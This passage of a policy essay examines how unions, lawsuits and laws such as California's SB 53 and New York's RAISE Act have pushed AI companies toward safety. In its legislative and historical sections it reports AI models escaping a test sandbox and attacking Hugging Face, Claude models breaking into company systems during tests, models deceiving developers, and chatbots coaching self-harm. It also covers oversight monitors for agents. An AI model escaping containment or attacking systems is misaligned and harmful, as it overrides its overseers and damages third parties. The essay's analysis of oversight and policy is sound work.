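Some people in the AI safety community have proposed using the same power for safety. Employees would sign an agreement to resign if their company crossed specified red lines. An independent body could keep the names secret, tell the company how many people had signed, and decide whether the company had crossed a line. The agreement might take effect only after a certain number had signed, so that nobody would have to leave alone. When one person resigns, the company loses only one employee and has one less critic inside, but hundreds of people resigning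 at once could delay a model by months.

The hardest part is choosing the red lines. If the pledge covers small breaches, managers will not believe that people would give up a fortune over one. If it covers only catastrophes, the resignations may come too late to prevent harm. Managers could also study the wording and stay just inside it, as they can with a safety framework. And a company that lost its most cautious employees might carry on with the rest. The pledge is most useful if nobody has to carry it out, so it depends heavily on whether managers believe the threat.

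OpenAI's staff had two advantages in 2023 that signatories of a safety pledge would lack. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, and many stood to make money from a planned share sale that Altman's departure had put in doubt. Keeping a safety pledge would go against signatories' financial interests. Non-profit research groups could offer jobs and visas to some of those who resigned, but the jobs would have to be real, and few such groups could suddenly hire dozens of people. The threat to resign may also weaken with time if AI takes over more of the research.

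### What Hollywood's strikes won

Screenwriters and actors do not build AI, but studios could use it to imitate or replace them. In its 2023 contract talks, the Writers Guild of America asked for limits on AI. The studios rejected them and offered annual meetings to discuss new technology. The writers then struck for 148 days, and actors joined them for much of that time. Video game performers struck over AI from July 2024 to June 2025. The table gives the main terms the strikers won.

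| Contract | Length of strike | Main limits on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters, 2023 | 148 days | Studios cannot treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and must tell writers if material they hand over came from AI |
| Film and television actors, 2023 | 118 days | Studios need an actor's consent to create or use a digital replica, and must notify the union if they plan to use a wholly synthetic performer instead of an actor |
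| Video game performers, 2025 | almost 11 months | Companies need consent for digital replicas, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike |

The right to suspend consent is especially useful because a company could otherwise use replicas of striking performers to keep working.

These agreements are much stronger than Google's principles, since a union can take a studio to arbitration for breaking one. They also fit American law well, because who writes a script affects pay and credit. But the writers did not win a ban on training AI on their scripts, only an acknowledgement that their union could still object to it. The actors' contract allows synthetic performers, and some members opposed the contract for that reason.

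The actors' union also got protection for non-members. In 2024 it backed a California law that makes vague contract terms about digital replicas unenforceable if the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union representing them in the negotiations.

### California's union-backed bills

In early 2026 the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored a package of bills on AI at work. Los Angeles Times' *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial* describes three of them:

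- Senate Bill 947 would require human oversight when an employer uses an algorithm to justify disciplining or firing someone.
- Senate Bill 951 would require 90 days' notice of AI-related layoffs affecting 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever is less.
- Assembly Bill 1331 would let workers leave surveillance devices behind when they enter toilets and certain staff areas, with a $500 penalty for employers that broke the rule.

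By early September nine bills on AI at work had reached Governor Gavin Newsom, who had until the end of the month to sign or veto them, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*. Getting them that far took considerable influence in the legislature. But the unions had lost at this stage before, in October 2025, when Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on automated firing and discipline, saying its restrictions were too broad. His office says no governor has done more to regulate AI for workers without killing jobs or innovation.

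### Do protections for jobs protect the public?

Rules that protect jobs can make other people safer when workers can catch a machine's mistakes. CBS News describes Nicolle Pillion, who answers calls from patients with urgent symptoms. Her hospital introduced software that analyses the emotion in her voice and uses pop-ups to prompt her to sound more empathetic during calls. She worries that the pop-ups could distract staff from recognising an emergency. This is one worker's account, and nobody has shown that the software harmed a patient, but a right to challenge such software would plausibly help patients as well as staff.

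Driverless vehicles are a harder case. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the Teamsters, a union whose members include many drivers, called on California to suspend the company's licence. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a large parked vehicle, the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo has an obvious interest in that comparison. Its published crash data also show far fewer injuries per mile than for human drivers in the same cities. If those figures are right, suspending the licence would protect drivers' jobs but lead to more injuries.

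The Teamsters also backed bills to require a trained person in every heavy driverless truck, but Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Trucks differ enough from taxis that Waymo's record does not show whether they need a person on board. That person might notice a fault, or might stop paying attention after hours with nothing to do. The union would want the person there in either case, so its support for the rule is weak evidence that the rule would make roads safer.

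Job protections have even less to do with the dangers that safety frameworks cover. A screenwriter's contract does not make it harder for someone to use AI to design a weapon, and requiring notice of layoffs would not make a dangerous model easier to control. A company's own researchers and engineers are best placed to object to those dangers from inside, but they have the least secure agreements.

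## What have campaigners, courts and lawmakers achieved over AI?

A legislature can bind every AI developer that operates in its territory, which a researcher cannot do by resigning over a danger. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws covering the most capable models. Both American laws are much weaker than their sponsors first proposed, and mostly require companies to describe their safety work without setting a standard for it. Lawsuits have produced faster changes on a narrower problem, the harm chatbots do to young users.

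### What California requires

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply only to developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it
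- publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk with each new model
- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns within the company.

All developers of such models, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. They are also barred from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general.

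A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Before 2026, no law written for the purpose required companies to follow their own frameworks. The state attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation, but that is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company with the full set of duties. Companies also still decide what their frameworks say, and they can weaken them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

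In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under California's new AI safety law, saying OpenAI had broken it by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The two sides disagreed about what the framework meant, and such disputes are likely to be common when companies write the rules that bind them.

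### How the bill shrank

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have done much more. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, and created a state board to update the rules. Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group, co-sponsored it. Technology companies and business groups opposed it, as did eight of California's members of Congress, who do not usually intervene in state bills. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

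In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet the law he signed a year later has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so its main duties cover fewer companies than SB 1047 would have. His stated objection therefore does not explain the outcome well. Industry opposition explains it better, although Newsom had also asked for more evidence, and the expert group he appointed after the veto recommended starting with transparency.

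SB 53 also shrank on its way through the legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million
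- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

The last change matters because outside testers and auditors are often contractors. The protections also cover only employees whose job is to deal with these risks. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal acts. Winshell (2025) criticises these late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final law also stops cities from writing their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models, like the rules Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote for genetic engineering in 1977.

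Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and its supporters included the state's main union federation and Anthropic. Even after the cuts, some of the largest technology companies spent millions on a last effort to stop it, according to Government Technology.

### The hack nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, but California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody is injured or killed, or if the harm is catastrophic. Nobody was hurt in the attack, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions. The law also covers models that deceive their developers, except during tests designed to bring out that behaviour.

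SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because it covered models that acted on their own in ways no user had requested, if this clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the original bill. But in July, Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law.

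On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another company's security and expose confidential information. This description closely fits the Hugging Face attack and would cover little else. The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, leaving hardly any time to act on it in 2026.

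California restored some of what it had cut. In September Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes a sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". But the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the main audit bill, describes the bill's framework as voluntary, so a frontier company can still decline an independent audit. Newsom also signed a law requiring child safety audits of companion chatbots, and the union-backed bill on automated firing and discipline.

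### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul said it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's language. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators did not accept this at first, then won back some of what she had removed. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, which they did in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

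| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
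| Who can update the rules | A new state board | The legislature | The legislature | An office of the state's financial regulator |

New York's new office may be the most important difference between its AI law and California's. Under California's law, the state's technology department can only recommend new definitions. Early steamboat laws were weak too, but the inspectors' board that Congress created in 1852 could write further rules and report on gaps.

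*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this gradual approach. It argues that legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, and that the disclosures will provide evidence for better ones. Illinois has also followed California's model. One of the report's writers co-led Newsom's expert group and may be inclined to think well of the result, but the report also says that California needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack supports this point, since the public learned of it only because the companies chose to disclose it.

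### Europe's rules, delays and ban

The European Union's AI Act has stronger enforcement. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the largest models also have to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The EU presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

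The European Parliament pushed for these duties in 2023, after ChatGPT made such models famous. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. The compromise kept the duties binding and added a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act.

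The EU has been less firm about "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Rules for these uses were due to take effect in August 2026. After European companies asked for a pause, the Commission proposed a delay, pointing out that the technical standards were not ready. An amendment passed in 2026 postponed most of the rules to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The companies' complaint was fair, since it is hard to comply with a rule before anyone has written the details. But people wrongly rejected by these systems will wait at least 16 months longer for protection.

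The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude or sexual images of real people. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and sometimes children in photographs, and Grok had posted the results publicly. Victims and campaigners protested, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers, then said it would block such edits of real people.

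The scandal almost certainly caused the ban. The amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include one. Legislators added it while considering the amendment, much as Congress added a requirement to prove drugs safe to a pending bill after the sulfanilamide deaths. X introduced its own limits within weeks, but they applied only to X, whereas the ban covers apps whose makers have no reputation to protect.

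### Can Washington override the states?

The technology industry's most ambitious response has been to seek a federal override of state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House proposed barring states from regulating AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that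 federal law already overrides some state AI laws.

None of these measures is a statute, and a president cannot repeal a state law by order, but the measures may still have had some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Colorado's governor had disliked the 2024 law from the start, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason.

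In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that their draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records and staff. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored the rule for a month could have owed $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The draft was therefore stricter than any state law in force, but the audits, like the freeze, would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

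The pair then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Since the November elections, Trahan has been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. For now, every state law remains in force unless a court blocks it.

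### Chatbots and the deaths of young users

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to AI characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of them. The company announced new protections for minors around the day she sued, and more that December, when two Texas families sued. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

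Character.AI made its largest concession on 29 October 2025, when it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month. By then, more families had sued, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry in September. California had passed a law on companion chatbots two weeks before the announcement, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before it. The company itself cited news reports and questions from regulators. It also said that minors were less than a tenth of its users, which made the change easier to accept.

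The lawsuits probably caused Character.AI's earliest protections, because hardly anything else had happened when the company announced them. The lawsuits were only one cause of the later ban, but they gave reporters and legislators most of their evidence, and without them there might have been no inquiry or bill for the company to fear. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

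The link is clearer at OpenAI. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI said the same day that it would introduce parental controls, and it launched them on 29 September. The lawsuit best explains the timing, although OpenAI may already have been planning the controls, and 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about child safety the day before the suit. The controls let parents set quiet hours, for example, and notify them if the system detects signs of serious distress. They work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts, so they do little for a teenager whose parents do not know about the chatbot.

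Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. Florida, which had sued in June, asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models. The judge has not yet ruled on Florida's motion, and the Hugging Face attack is a likelier reason for the pause than the motion.

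### A suit to halt development

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups cite the executives' own statements, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of disaster.

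To sue under this law, a plaintiff must have lost money or property. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. That argument has a chance, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on a similar basis. The order they want is much harder to get, because a judge would have to shut down the main activity of five large companies largely over harm that has not happened yet. A judge would probably leave that decision to legislators.

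The suit could still force the companies to hand over internal documents about what they knew, as tobacco companies had to. It could also make executives less candid, because lawyers will advise them against giving public warnings if those warnings can become evidence against the company.

### The midterms

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections. The largest industry group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mostly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted a single national standard for AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Other state legislators could see how much might be spent against them if they sponsored a similar bill. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which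 supports candidates who favour AI safety laws.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in 2026. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, some of these voters may have been thinking mainly about electricity bills. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided few contests beyond some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well. The pro-safety groups' results do not prove that their money was effective, because a group that backed Democrats that year was likely to look successful.

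The new Congress is more likely to pass a strong AI law, but Trump would have to sign it. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone voted, they would need 290 and 67 to override a veto. They would also usually need 60 votes in the Senate to get a bill to a vote.

Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, then decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws. It now plans an AI regulator, whose value will depend on whether it can inspect and penalise companies.

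### The case against these laws

Some critics think the laws cover the wrong companies. CalChamber and two technology trade groups argued in their comments on SB 53 that a small developer could build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They were right that annual revenue is a poor measure of danger. But exempting smaller companies addresses another common complaint, that safety rules crush start-ups. A legislature could avoid both problems by basing the duties on what a model can do, although somebody would then have to test models from every developer.

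The cost of complying with many different laws is a better argument for a single national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, believes inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and could make some services leave certain states. This is plausible for laws on hiring software or age checks, which affect thousands of companies. The argument is much weaker for frontier models, because only a few large developers are subject to the full duties and New York copied most of California's wording. Butler (2025), who heads a privacy group, says in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws.

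Critics also warn that regulation will slow useful work. The trade groups complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, with no chance to correct it first. SB 53 partly addresses this by basing the penalty on how serious the violation is. The California law has been in force for less than a year, and nobody has yet shown that it delayed a useful product or prevented an accident.

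Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the bill would require its competitors to do what Anthropic said it already did. This is a mild version of the bootlegger's motive, since the law would burden Anthropic less than a company with no framework. But the law exempts smaller companies, so Anthropic was not using it to keep newcomers out. In its letter, Anthropic warned that without the law, companies might "face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, citing competition. SB 53 allowed this because it lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes a justification, which Anthropic did.

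## How far does the comparison with past technologies hold?

Much of the case for regulating frontier AI, instead of trusting companies' own policies, comes from history. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers of dangerous technologies mostly adopted binding guardrails only under pressure from workers, the public, courts or governments.
2. Frontier AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made the pressure necessary.
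3. So AI companies' own policies will probably not keep the risks at a level that the people exposed to them would accept.

The conclusion is only probable, because the first premise has exceptions, such as Volvo's seat belt. Even if the conclusion is true, outside pressure can still fail or produce a bad rule.

If "binding" meant only legally enforceable, the first premise would be almost true by definition, because a rule that a company cannot drop nearly always comes from outside it. A more useful question is whether companies provided costly protection of any kind, and kept providing it, before anyone pressed them.

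### The cases people remember

The best-known cases have many victims and a public fight, which is why people wrote about them. When an engineer spots a danger in a drawing and changes the design, there are no victims or congressional hearings to write about. Abandoned products are even harder to find. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built a tool that identified people from photographs of their faces and had decided not to release it. Google may have feared privacy lawsuits, but few people would have known about the decision if Schmidt hadn't mentioned it. A start-up called Clearview AI later built a similar tool and sold it to police forces.

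The famous cases could be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 hazards come to light and developers quietly fix 50 of them. Campaigners demand laws on 40 of the others and win 20. A historian who studied only those 20 laws would find outside pressure behind every one, although developers had supplied 50 of the 70 safeguards without such pressure. The historian might also conclude that campaigns usually succeed, when half of these failed.

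Studies of disasters have a similar problem. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, review accidents such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand but did not act on them. They are probably right about these accidents, but investigators look for ignored warnings after an accident, and hardly anyone counts the warnings that companies heeded. Internal documents can mislead too, because many become public through lawsuits against companies that have already hurt someone.

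Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology have noticed some of these difficulties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them acknowledge that nobody can rerun history without a given decision, that the early nuclear age happened only once, and that the surviving records may be biased. Hatz concludes that the comparison is valuable, but the review left out works that made no recommendations for AI, which probably favoured writers who had found the comparison useful.

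A fair sample would start with hazards instead of laws. Researchers could:

- list every serious hazard that doctors, insurers and engineers had described in several industries by a certain year
- follow each one for several decades, including those that nobody fixed and the products that companies dropped
- record what a guardrail would have cost, whom it would have protected, and who was asking for it
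- compare places where unions, courts and newspapers were strong with places where they were weak.

This would take a lot of work, and companies would have to open their archives. Loke's search for cases of self-restraint has the opposite bias.

Choosing famous cases probably does exaggerate how often developers need pressure. But unpublicized fixes are likely to be most common where they are cheap or where customers will pay for them, and the argument about AI concerns guardrails that could make a company lose its lead. Some of the evidence also comes from ordinary companies. The studies of Responsible Care covered thousands of chemical plants, most of which never had a famous accident. American railways put air brakes on nearly all their passenger trains but left most freight cars without them. The first premise therefore holds in a narrower form: without pressure, developers seldom pay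 for an expensive guardrail that mainly protects people who are not their customers.

### What has to be similar?

Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is software, which is easy to copy and hard to detect, and that it has far more civilian uses than a bomb. Hatz replies that a comparison can help even when the technologies differ a lot. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This defence does not much help the argument from history, which uses past cases to predict what companies will do. For that prediction to work, AI has to resemble the earlier technologies in whatever caused developers to behave as they did.

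Three conditions seem to have mattered most: the guardrail was expensive, other people suffered most of the harm, and a company that acted alone risked losing business to its competitors. All three apply to frontier AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now let their competitors' behaviour affect their safety policies. Private companies also lead AI development, as they did with railways and matches. In this respect, railways are a better comparison than the first nuclear weapons, which governments built.

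Like companies in other industries, AI companies have a reason to discount bad results from their own tests. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank. The bank then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its depositors withdrew their money. An AI company that tests its own models could make the same mistake, though outside evaluators make it harder to hide.

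Frontier AI still differs from past technologies in at least five important ways. Some of these differences weaken the hope that outside pressure will work, but whether companies can do without that pressure is a separate question.

### A catastrophe without a series of accidents

By 1893 the Interstate Commerce Commission could count hundreds of deaths a year from coupling railway cars, and later counts showed whether the new couplers helped. The worst AI disaster might be the first of its kind, and there might be no chance to correct mistakes afterwards. The usual practice of passing laws after a disaster would then be useless.

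A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose companies had released 100 frontier models without a catastrophe, and each release had the same probability *p* of causing one. The chance of no catastrophe in 100 releases would be (1 − *p*)^100, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 per cent. So the record would rule out risks well above 3 per cent per release, but not a risk of 1 or 2 per cent, which would be far too high if a catastrophe could kill millions of people. Newer models are more capable, so the record of older ones may be a poor guide to their risks.

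Smaller failures often come before a major one. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without hurting anyone, and Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Claude models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Regulators could treat such incidents as airlines treat near misses. But California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and near misses can reassure people as well as alarm them. Before Challenger exploded, engineers had found damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights, but managers came to accept the damage because those flights had landed safely.

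Kroll and colleagues reject the assumption that AI is too new for traditional safety methods to apply. The Hugging Face attack supports their view, since both OpenAI's models and its test environment failed. They also reject discussions of existential risk, partly because they think these distract from how failures develop in real organisations. This goes further than their evidence supports, because we cannot judge from past disasters how bad a future one could be.

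### The people at risk

Unlike brakemen, who lost fingers on the job, and miners, who breathed in mine dust, an AI researcher who notices a dangerous model is in no more danger than anyone else. Brundage and colleagues point out that people outside AI companies bear risks they have little ability to examine or contest.

In the worst case, the people building AI would not be safe either. Anderson Morris reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said AI's developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. But fear of a shared disaster is a weak reason for any one employee to act, because resigning may cost that person a fortune while barely changing the risk. Brakemen had a similar problem, since one man's refusal to couple cars would not have changed the law. But they had unions, and everyone in the trade could see their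 injuries.

People outside an industry have won strong safety rules before. Patients could not strike, but they still got laws requiring companies to show that drugs were safe and effective. Those laws came only after harm was publicised, so pressure is less likely to come in time when the people at risk are outsiders rather than workers, but this is no reason to think that companies will need less of it.

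### When AI does the research

AI companies have sometimes changed course because their staff objected. That influence depends on how much the company needs its staff, and Anthropic's own figures suggest this need could change quickly.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | More than 80% (May 2026) | More than 90% (September 2026) |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) | More than 45 times as much (third quarter of 2026) |
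| AI research and development led by Claude | Less than 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Employees | 940 (end of 2024) | 5,300 (September 2026) |

The earlier code figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the later ones from its filing to sell shares to the public, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic sells the product it is praising, and it may not have measured both sets of figures in exactly the same way. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), which gives the staff numbers, notes that the filing does not define a "contribution" to the code.

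The research figure is probably more relevant to bargaining power. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

AI agents can already do some safety research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, two researchers spent about a week studying whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing power. The researchers had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. But if agents can do much of the work, a safety researcher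 who threatens to resign has less influence.

However, Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold while Claude was taking over the coding, so automation has not yet reduced the company's need for people. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that none of the six leading models it tested on its own work in November 2026 met the standard it expects of employees. Anthropic says that people are still better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust.

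People who do only 10 per cent of the work may still have more than 10 per cent of their former power. If the rest of the work cannot continue without them, a walkout could stop all of it, and each engineer's absence would delay far more code than before. A walkout achieves much less if the agents can carry on alone for months. Anthropic now seems closer to the first situation, but the people it cannot do without may increasingly be a small group of senior researchers, some of whom founded the company or help to run it.

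Automation could also mean that fewer employees see problems they could warn others about. Raj reports that around 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. A monitoring system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, but passed only about 50 of the most urgent cases to people.

Coal miners lost much of their bargaining power over several decades as the industry's workforce shrank. AI researchers could lose theirs in a few years, though nobody knows when. That possibility is a serious objection to relying on staff pressure, but it also makes the companies' own policies less trustworthy, because fewer people inside would be able to defend those policies.

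### Knowledge that outsiders lack

The Franklin Institute could burst boilers in a quarry to learn why steamboats exploded. Outside groups cannot easily build a frontier model to see how it behaves, so they depend on what developers will show them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that outsiders can learn a lot but may be able to publish little of it. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated how fast progress was accelerating.

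But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, which is better than silent editing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, saying that publication risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster"; he also called the information commercially sensitive. The safety concern is reasonable, but it would not stop Anthropic from giving the full evidence to a regulator in confidence.

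Regulators have depended on developers' knowledge before, sometimes with fatal results. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a control system for its 737 MAX was safe partly because it had worked on a military aircraft. The two systems differed in important ways, and two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Regulators can hire their own experts and demand access to data, as nuclear and drug regulators do. But AI changes faster than aircraft or drugs, so a regulator would need to keep staff inside the companies, or its assessments could be out of date by the time they were read.

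### Rivalry between countries

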